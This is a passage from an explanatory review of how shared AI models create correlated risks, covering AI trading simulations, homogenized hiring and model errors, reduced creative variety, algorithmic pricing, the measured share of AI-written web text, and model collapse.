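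The Bank has also begun to simulate AI traders. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes an April letter to Parliament that promised simulations focused on herding, where many traders make the same move. In Project Logos, the Bank and the London innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements aim to watch language models manage portfolios in an artificial market. The July report describes the project's purpose but gives no findings. Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) reports that officials were also studying whether circuit breakers or kill switches could halt trading if AI models malfunctioned. By October, the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

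### Do AI traders act alike?

Academic experiments have produced some early numbers. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the answers. They then removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained, because traders who all buy an underpriced asset help the market. The remainder measured each model's tendency to buy or sell for other reasons.

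These tendencies matter only if models share them. If N traders have leftover behaviour with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. The first figure is about twice the second, so even an unlimited number of such models would be only about as diverse as two independent traders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

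More capable models acted more alike. Across the 21 pairs of models, average capability explained 47% or 58% of the variation in correlation, depending on the benchmark. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, and Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers would not address the main cause. That conclusion seems premature, because a real effect could easily go unnoticed in so few same-provider pairs. They list eight models for these experiments, two from each of four providers, so there could be at most four such pairs. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, so the evidence on capability is weaker than it would be from 21 independent pairs.

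The researchers next put models into a simulated market for one asset, alongside "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each run used copies of a single model, and the researchers measured the average distance between price and true value. The price stayed closer to the true value when language models made up more of the traders. With no noise traders, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Acting alike helped here because the models agreed on a roughly correct value.

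False information reversed this. In every round, all the models read eight comments claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the error was five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's trades moved the price towards its true value, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. With neutral comments, the figure was 100% for all three.

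This is good evidence that a shared false source can turn AI traders from a stabilising force into a destabilising one. It is weaker evidence that they herd on their own, because the comments included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate. Noise traders do not respond to comments, so the comparison does not show whether people who saw the same comments would have done better. Isolating the effect of sharing a model would require running the same market with copies of one model and again with a mixture, which the study did not do.

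### What an AI version would look like

The logic of delta-CoVaR carries over to AI services fairly directly. The question becomes how much likelier a service is to fail when a particular model fails:

P(service fails | model down) − P(service fails | model working)

Suppose a bank has 2,000 hours of logs for its fraud checker and the model the checker relies on. The model was down for 20 hours, and the checker failed in 12 of them. The checker also failed in 20 of the other 1,980 hours. The checker's chance of failing is 60% when the model is down and about 1% otherwise, a difference of 59 percentage points. An analyst could repeat this for every service and weight the results by the number of people who rely on each.

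SRISK also has a counterpart, which measures a shortfall of computing capacity instead of capital. For example, three providers might handle 50, 30 and 20 units of demand, each able to take on 10% more. If the largest fails, the other two can absorb only 5 of its 50 units. The shortfall is 45 units, and it would be larger if some customers could not switch quickly. The FSB's indicators of concentration and substitutability are roughly the inputs for this calculation.

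AI is easier to study than banking in one respect, because banking crises are rare while online AI services have outages often enough to learn from. The FSB points to a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) that found links between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, price variance and the gap between buying and selling prices. Outages can serve as natural experiments if their timing is unrelated to the market. Even then, a cloud failure might take down both a model and a service that doesn't use it, and the formula would wrongly attribute the service's failure to the model.

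Outages are also easier to detect than shared errors because they leave gaps in logs. A model that keeps running but misprices the same loans at fifty banks leaves no such gap. Detecting its errors would require giving many models the same cases and comparing their mistakes.

For either kind of failure, regulators lack a record of which institutions use which model and version for which decisions. They would also need to know each service's backup, since two banks that switch to the same one could still fail together. AI providers hold some of this information, and financial regulators often cannot compel them to share it. Trading may be the easiest place to start. European rules already require firms to record which algorithm made an investment decision, but each firm uses its own codes, so algorithms with different codes may use the same language model. If firms also recorded the model's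 name and version, regulators could check after a crash whether the sellers had relied on the same model.

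## How is homogenization by shared AI models measured?

Banks that rely on one AI model could fail together, and a similar worry arises wherever many people use the same few models. Researchers call it homogenization, but they use the word for three different things:

- every employer or lender rejects the same people
- everyone who asks an AI for help ends up with similar text and ideas
- competing firms set similar prices or sell similar products

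Each kind of homogenization needs its own measure because the losses differ. A rejected applicant can lose a livelihood, readers miss ideas that nobody wrote down, and customers lose money.

### The same people rejected everywhere

Outcome homogenization means that the same people or cases get the same result from every decision-maker more often than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure it for bad results with a ratio:

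ratio = observed rate of failure everywhere ÷ rate expected if decisions were independent

Suppose three employers each reject 20% of the same applicants. If they decide independently, all three will reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of them. If all three actually reject 6%, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 7.5. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. Three employers using the same model would all reject the same 20%, which gives a ratio of 25.

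The ratio measures overlap, not the amount of damage. If three employers each rejected 80% of applicants independently, 51% of applicants would be rejected by all three. If the employers all used the same model, that share would rise by 29 percentage points to 80%, yet the ratio would be only 1.6. It therefore helps to also report the excess in percentage points, which is 5.2 in the first example.

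Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test whether systems that share components fail the same people. They trained models for related tasks, such as predicting from US census records whether someone has a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same people's records usually overlapped more in their failures than models trained on different people's records, although the two sets of models had nearly identical error rates. The overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

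Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, did not always increase overlap. In tests on photos of faces, models built on a shared foundation model overlapped less than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that the models trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of one photo collection. In tests on text, overlap was greatest when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it.

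Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On all eleven test datasets, the three available systems all got the same cases wrong more often than independence predicts. The ratio follows from the error rates in the paper, as these four datasets illustrate:

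| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotion (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 |

The highest ratio here goes with the fewest failures, which is another reason not to read it as a measure of harm.

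When one system improved, it was least likely to fix the errors that its rivals also made. These shared errors made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed but only about 10% of those it did fix. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system fixed 78 such errors on the WAIMAI dataset and made 78 new ones.

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers, all of which screened applicants with algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning, and a model for each position either recommends them or doesn't. On average, the models rejected 42% of applications.

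Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If every position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% if rejections were independent. These baselines are rough, but when the researchers used each position's actual rejection rate, they still found more people without a recommendation than expected, for every number of applications. Part of the explanation is that the vendor reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against them at many employers.

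When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people apply to few jobs, and often to similar ones. In a simulation that took this into account, an applicant needed to send 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening. But the fictitious CVs were designed to be equally appealing, which weakens the contrast. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers who decide separately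 will still tend to reject the weakest ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often human recruiters would have agreed about pymetrics's applicants.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a harder set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

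*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations are hard to interpret because an event that surprises one forecaster usually surprises the others. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no data or methods.

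Hard questions cause a similar problem in multiple-choice tests. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, two models might each answer 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. Each model is then wrong 30% of the time, so a simple independence baseline predicts that both will be wrong on 9% of questions. But even if only difficulty links their answers, both will be wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall.

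Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same kind of leaderboard data with a baseline that accounts for how difficult each question is and how likely each wrong answer is to be chosen. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent. The baseline learns which questions are hard from the models' own answers, so a mistake that every model makes looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they could not distinguish the correlation from noise, but it reappeared as they added other companies' models. On one leaderboard, they could not tell which explanation was right. On the other, models clustered by developer rather than by the subjects they were good at, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some homogenization is real. They also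 prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation. Analysts therefore need to justify a baseline by what they believe about how models behave, not by how well it fits.

Whether a case was hard makes no difference to a person whom every system fails, but it does affect which remedy might work. A second vendor may help if the first vendor's models share a flaw, but not if the person's CV would confuse anybody.

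### The same ideas for everyone

Variety is a property of a collection, not of any single work, as *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) points out, so researchers have to compare many people's attempts at the same task. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some could request story ideas from GPT-4. Readers who didn't know about this option rated the stories of writers with access to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable the story was), with the largest gains among the least creative writers.

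The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. Access to AI ideas raised similarity by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a 100-point scale. The unaided stories' similarity scores spanned 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range.

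Other experiments have also found that AI reduces variety. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimates that AI help lowers the variety of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. This is a large effect, but the estimate comes from only six comparisons with 1,017 participants. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a finding that human essays added two to eight times as much to collective variety as GPT-4's essays did.

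The loss also depends on how many people use the AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measure variety as the average difference between two randomly chosen works. If a share x of people use the same AI, then:

variety = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

H is the average difference between two unaided works, A between two AI-assisted works, and M between one of each. If H = 1, A = 0.4 and M = 0.9, variety (the average difference between any two works) falls to 0.98 when a tenth of people use the AI, 0.80 when half do and 0.40 when everyone does. Most of the loss comes after half of people use the AI, so a trial with few users would understate it. If M is greater than H, because the AI's ideas are unlike people's, the first users add variety.

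One task in the experiment asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People suggested a drifting cloud, aliens draining the stars, and an artist erasing an illusion. The AI gave three explanations, all versions of drifting dark matter. The variety of answers fell most when users copied the AI's answer, and less when they wrote the draft themselves or edited the AI's. More variety remained when users could develop ideas with the AI in smaller steps and the AI drew on a mixture of models and personas.

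The loss of variety also depends on what people are rewarded for. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials in which people rewarded for originality wrote more varied pieces with AI than people rewarded only for quality. The originality group kept using the AI but copied less of its text. A measurement of a model's effect in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

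Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, cast doubt on whether switching between companies' models would do much to reduce homogenization. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models and found that answers from different models were on average 71% to 82% similar, as measured by embeddings. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

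*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that these percentages lack a fair comparison. The original paper's baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. For such pairs, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range between models. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs passed 0.8, which they treat as the original paper's threshold for convergence.

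Some of the effect remains. Pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from a different set of models. Neither team asked people to write the same metaphors. But Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who compared models with people on creative tasks and found the models' responses much more alike than people's. So models probably do converge, but the raw percentages exaggerate how much.

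### Prices and products

Pricing algorithms can weaken competition in two ways. Separate algorithms can each learn that undercutting a rival brings retaliation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two competing firms and found that learned retaliation made high prices each firm's best response in 36% of runs. Competitors can also buy the same software, which may set their prices as if they were one business.

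*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarizes field evidence from Germany that where two petrol stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This suggests the algorithms were affecting each other, since software that only forecast demand better should have helped a single adopter too. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) cites research linking pricing algorithms to higher rents and lower occupancy in the United States.

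*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about a shared supplier. It studies the large batteries that sell power to Australia's grid, which use software to write their bids every five minutes. Two programs, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software is known. Eschenbaum took moments when a battery was holding back power at a high price and recalculated the market's outcome as if it had bid lower.

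In the evening peak, batteries passed up profitable sales when those sales would have cut the profits of rivals' batteries on the same software. They behaved as though these rivals' profits counted about as much as their owner's. This happened only where one program ran more than roughly 30% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Eschenbaum also assembled 500 comparison groups of batteries with different software, and none explained the behaviour as well as shared software did. The behaviour could have arisen without anyone designing the software to collude.

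Eschenbaum estimates that consumers pay about $5.5 million a year as a result, $3.1 million attributable to Autobidder and $2.4 million to Mosaic. That is modest for a national electricity market, and the estimate holds all other bids fixed. But the study provides an indicator, a baseline and an attribution, and few studies of shared AI systems provide all three. A regulator who looked only at battery ownership would have counted independent competitors and missed the problem.

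Algorithms don't always raise prices. The study of e-commerce platforms cites theoretical work in which better forecasts lower prices. It also finds evidence that prices might be lower when sellers use algorithms both to set prices and to bid for advertising.

There is less evidence about the variety of products. *One Tool, One Taste?* describes a gain in individual creativity and a loss of collective diversity when people build websites by telling an AI what they want. Competition may limit this sameness, because a firm can gain by standing out. Kim and colleagues cite a model by Raghavan (2024) in which a firm may do better by using a different language model from its competitors than by using the most accurate one. Competition is less likely to correct sameness in prices, because firms profit when their prices move together.

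### Could a shared model still be better?

A shared model can be more accurate than the varied judgements it replaces. Suppose 100 good candidates all apply to the same three employers, and each employer independently wrongly rejects 20% of them. That makes 60 wrong rejections, but on average fewer than one candidate gets no offers. If all three employers switch to one model that wrongly rejects only 5%, wrong rejections fall to 15, but five candidates get no offers. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to get no offers than to get one offer instead of three.

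Theoretical results are also mixed. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because its failures coincide. Peng and Garg found in 2024 that a shared algorithm can also help applicants find suitable jobs.

Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by having 20 language models rate real CVs. When 20 simulated firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had picked a quarter of applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%, but random selection is a poor way to hire because it ignores qualifications.

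The results changed when each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who got a job liked it better on average when all the firms used one model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending only a few applications was also less of a disadvantage. With one shared model, applicants who sent thirty applications were about twice as likely to be hired as those who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

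The firms did best when they used the latest models from several companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly selected models. Among the arrangements with language models, the firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. Accuracy and variety both helped in this simulation, but the gain in accuracy helped more.

Answers are also sometimes common because they are right. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a study of 52,000 chess players who improved with AI feedback while their openings became less varied. Some of the abandoned openings were presumably bad. The AI traders in Ross and colleagues' experiment kept prices accurate as long as the value they agreed on was roughly correct.

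Human decisions are correlated too. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 photos of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results overlapped more than the models' did. But the models' overlap varied with skin tone. On the darkest skin, both models failed on the same photo 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

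### What comparison would decide the matter?

The harm from a shared model should be measured against what would have happened without it, though independence is a more convenient baseline. In the example with three employers, all three rejected the same 6% of applicants. If human recruiters would all have rejected the same 5%, the shared model increased that share by 1 percentage point, not by the 5.2 points measured against independence.

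A decisive test in hiring would screen the same real applicants in three ways: with the employers' previous methods, with a different model for each employer, and with one model for all employers. Comparing the shared model with the previous methods would show whether the change did any harm. Comparing it with equally accurate separate models would isolate the effect of sharing. A vendor could run the algorithmic part of the test on stored records, as pymetrics did for its 939 applicants. Accuracy is harder to establish because nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have performed, so some employers would have to interview a few of them at random.

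The equivalent test for writing and ideas needs to give the same task to people working unaided, people who all use one model and people who use different models. Judges who don't know which group a piece came from should also rate the ideas that disappear, since losing bad ones does little harm. In any setting, Jo and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis under every reasonable baseline and investigating any result that changes.

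The useful comparison for prices is between markets where rivals use the same program and similar markets where they use different ones. A rise in margins after two petrol stations both adopt software doesn't distinguish between these cases. Eschenbaum's comparison groups come closer to doing so, but Eschenbaum first had to list by hand which batteries use which software.

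## Is AI-generated text degrading the data that models learn from?

Language models learn largely from the public web, and AI now writes part of it, so the sameness of one model generation's output could carry over into the next. Finding out whether this does harm requires measuring both how much AI-generated text there is and how much it damages the models that learn from it. The amount of AI-generated text is only an indicator, because it could rise a lot without any harm if, for example, people mostly used AI to fix the grammar of accurate pages.

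### How much of the web does AI write?

Nobody can check who wrote billions of pages, so researchers use detectors, which flag text that has the statistical habits of AI writing. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI text that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human text that it correctly leaves alone. The pages it flags are a mixture of real detections and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

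Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 85% sensitivity and 96% specificity flags 10% of pages. The true share of AI pages is (0.10 − 0.04) ÷ (0.85 − 0.04), or about 7.4%. In a sample of 10,000 pages, the detector would flag 630 of the 741 AI pages and 370 of the 9,259 human ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. When AI text is rare, small changes in specificity can greatly change the estimate. At 90% specificity, false alarms alone would account for the whole 10%, and the estimated share would be zero.

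Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used a more elaborate version of this correction. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 web snapshots that Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive, took between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

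The most important sites hold only a small part of the web, so a simple random sample would have included few of their pages. The researchers therefore ranked the domains in each snapshot by PageRank, which gives a site a higher score when many other sites link to it, especially high-scoring ones. They divided the ranking into six tiers and drew 20,000 domains per snapshot, including all of the roughly 900 in the top tier. They then picked pages at random within each domain and weighted the results to represent all pages with at least 500 characters of text.

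Open Pangram, a classifier trained on examples of human and AI writing, scored every page for signs of AI text. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only the pages containing English. The researchers estimated false-alarm rates from the 30 snapshots taken before 2022, when the web held so little AI text that nearly every flag was a mistake. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, so a single correction for the whole web would have been badly wrong. The researchers estimated sensitivity from collections of text of known origin. Open Pangram caught 72% of the AI text in one large English collection but only 36% in other languages. The statistical model estimates these error rates together with the share of AI text and allows the error rates to change once, after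 2021.

The growth was uneven. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, compared with 11.6% of pages on the most central sites. The two least connected tiers hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the increase. The share was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. It was about 30% for .com addresses and 6% for .gov and .edu. A developer who favours well-connected or institutional sites therefore starts with a much smaller share of AI text than the overall figure.

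The published margin of error, 22.9–24.4%, makes the estimate look more certain than it is. When Visokay and colleagues ran a small pilot that let the false-alarm rate drift continuously instead of shifting once, the estimate for 2026 fell to between 9% and 22%. After 2021, a rise in flags can come from more AI text or more false alarms, and the flags alone are not enough to tell which. The two detectors also disagree more than expected. Binoculars caught 34–73% of the AI text in the English test collections, but in recent snapshots it flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. Under the statistical model, this is because Binoculars works badly on ordinary web pages, but false alarms from Open Pangram could produce the same pattern. Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector from the company behind Open Pangram, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. Running it on a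 sample of pages from 2026 would help to settle which explanation is right, but the company charges by the word, and the researchers used it only on old pages and test collections.

### Why do other counts differ?

Estimates of how common AI-generated text is online range from 10% to 74%, but the studies counted different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, ran Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and flagged 10%. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an industry survey that found some AI text on 74% of new English pages. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that AI writes half of new articles.

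| Count | Pages covered | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The English-only pages among these | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, counted if mainly AI-generated | About 50% |
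| Industry survey that Liu and Han cite | English pages first found in April 2025, counted if they contain any AI text | 74% |

Much of the gap comes from the age of the pages. If 30% of web pages are new and AI wrote half of those, AI has written only 15% of all pages. The 35% figure is less representative than it looks because only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology notes. Graphite's figure covers only articles and lists, 55,400 of them according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

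Pew's 10% is far below the 33% for English-only pages, and age doesn't explain the difference. Pew did not correct for the AI text its detector missed or limit its sample to pages with plenty of text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would have flagged 13–19% of all English-language captures, which accounts for much but not all of the gap. Pew also seems to have set its detector more cautiously, since the detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT.

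Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that growth in the AI share of all web pages has nearly doubled. A flat share of new articles can still raise the share of all pages, as new pages join older ones with less AI text, but it would not speed up that growth so much. AI text is probably spreading through other kinds of pages, such as business sites, or people are publishing more of it.

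### Model collapse in the simplest case

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It can happen even when every model fits its data as well as possible.

Suppose the truth is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with variance σ². The first "model" is a bell curve fitted to 100 samples from it. The second is a bell curve fitted to 100 samples from the first, and so on. On average, the squared distance between a sample and the true mean is σ². But the fit measures distances from the samples' own mean, which lies closer to them. That mean misses the true one by an average squared distance of σ²/100, so the expected variance of the fitted curve is:

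σ² − σ²/100 = 0.99σ²

Each generation cuts the expected variance by another 1%, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 generations. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes this average loss, but the random errors still compound and a typical chain still narrows. Larger samples make the process much slower. With a million samples, the expected loss is one part in a million per generation.

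Rare words can disappear in a single round of training. If a word makes up 1 in 1,000 words of real text, a sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that only counts words in the sample would then give the missing word a probability of zero, and later models trained only on its output could not bring the word back.

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous in a 2024 *Nature* article, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. According to Liu and Han's summary, a language model that learned repeatedly from its own output first lost the rare parts of the distribution, and then its quality declined.

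In medicine, rare findings are often the important ones. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on real clinical records, then trained each new generation only on the previous one's output. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary of the radiology reports had fallen from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports. The rate of false reassurance tripled to 40%.

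The same experiments show how easily an assessor could choose the wrong indicator. In notes from glaucoma patients, terms for distinguishing types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common over the generations. Vocabulary more than tripled, which could be mistaken for a gain in variety, but the new words were largely irrelevant.

### What difference does human text make?

These chains throw away all human text after the first generation, which a developer has no reason to do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models avoid collapse if each generation adds its output to the existing data instead of replacing it. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found a slow decline when each generation trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) describes the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues more cautiously, saying that accumulating data slows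 collapse but does not always prevent it.

Estimating an average shows why keeping old data helps. Suppose the first estimate has an expected squared error of one unit. If every generation replaces the data, each generation adds another unit, making 101 units after 100 generations. If every generation keeps the old data, the first AI-written batch is half of the total, so it shifts the estimate by half of its own error. The next batch is a third of the total, and so on. The expected squared error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds 1.65 units. It never returns to one unit, because a model's output contains no new information about the truth.

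Improvement requires fresh human text. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analyse a simple language model that learns how often each word follows a given context. In every generation, part of its training data is new human text and the rest comes from the previous model, and the learner cannot tell them apart. If s is the AI share, and the datasets are large and stay the same size, the squared error settles at:

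long-run error = error with human text only ÷ (1 − s²)

| AI share of training data | Long-run error, relative to human text only |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.01 |
| 24% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.33 |
| 90% | 5.26 |

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of the web is AI-generated. At that share, the error is only 6% higher, and about 6% more data would make up for it. The damage from one more AI page depends heavily on how many already exist, as with load on a power grid. If datasets keep growing and the human share stays above some fixed level, the error eventually approaches zero. But when only 10% of the data is human-written, each dataset has to be about five times as large as the last to guarantee that the next model improves.

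Filtering AI-written pages out of training data helps even when the detector is mediocre. If 24 of 100 pages are AI-written, and the detector catches 72% of those and wrongly flags 4.5% of the human ones, removing the flagged pages leaves about 73 human pages and 7 AI ones. This cuts the AI share from 24% to about 8.5%. Filtering would help much less in languages where the detector catches only 36% of AI text.

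Bakshi and Chakraborty's model is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that AI text is a fair sample of what the previous model learned. Liu and Han cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's output is already less diverse than its training data. Suppose a rare word appears 20% less often in models' output than in their training data. If AI text makes up 24% of the training data, the word's frequency in that data settles at about 94% of its original level. Adding more data from the same mixture would not reverse this small loss.

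In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) study the more abstract question of whether a learner can still succeed when an adversary mixes the learner's past outputs, including mistakes, into the genuine examples. The learner must eventually produce only sentences that are both valid and new. Feeding back old outputs makes the task no harder if a fixed number of examples must be enough for every possible language, but it makes some tasks impossible if the number may depend on the language. Ignoring every sentence it has already produced could cause the learner to discard genuine examples that it needs.

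### One supplier, or one set of search results

Real models also learn from one another's text, most of which comes from a few companies' models. Liu and Han tested whether a model that supplies most of the text pulls the others towards its own style. In each of five generations, eight small models from six organisations wrote text, and every model then trained on the shared pool, starting from its original state. The share of the pool written by one of the models, Phi-2, ranged from an eighth to nine tenths across runs.

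When all eight models contributed equally to the pool, common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words, but no model started repeating itself. Increasing Phi-2's share never brought the other models closer to its writing than equal shares did. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the models moved in much the same direction as with equal shares but ended about two and a half generations behind. The slowdown was smaller or absent when either of two other models wrote half of the pool. Human text also slowed the drift. When it filled half of the pool, the models ended about 1.7 generations behind a comparable run without it.

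This is somewhat reassuring about market concentration, but each pool held only 2,100 texts and no model had more than 3 billion parameters. Wang's experiments used GPT-2, an older small model. Drawing the AI text from several models helped slightly when all the training data was AI-written and made no clear difference when half was. The share of AI text mattered more than the number of models that wrote it.

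AI text can also narrow a model's answers without any retraining. Many chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulated what happens when those pages include the model's own writing. Starting from real web pages, a model answered a question and expanded one answer into an article, which replaced one of the pages before the next round. Asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, the model at first gave ten different answers in ten attempts. After five rounds, all ten answers named exactly the same people.

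Across three versions of the simulation, 79.6% of 1,528 runs ended with the models giving essentially the same answer every time. Even one self-written page could start this narrowing, because the models cited their own writing disproportionately, and differences in quality did not explain this. Without self-written pages, the answers stayed varied. Repeated runs on the Twitch question ended with different streamers, so the final answer depended partly on chance.

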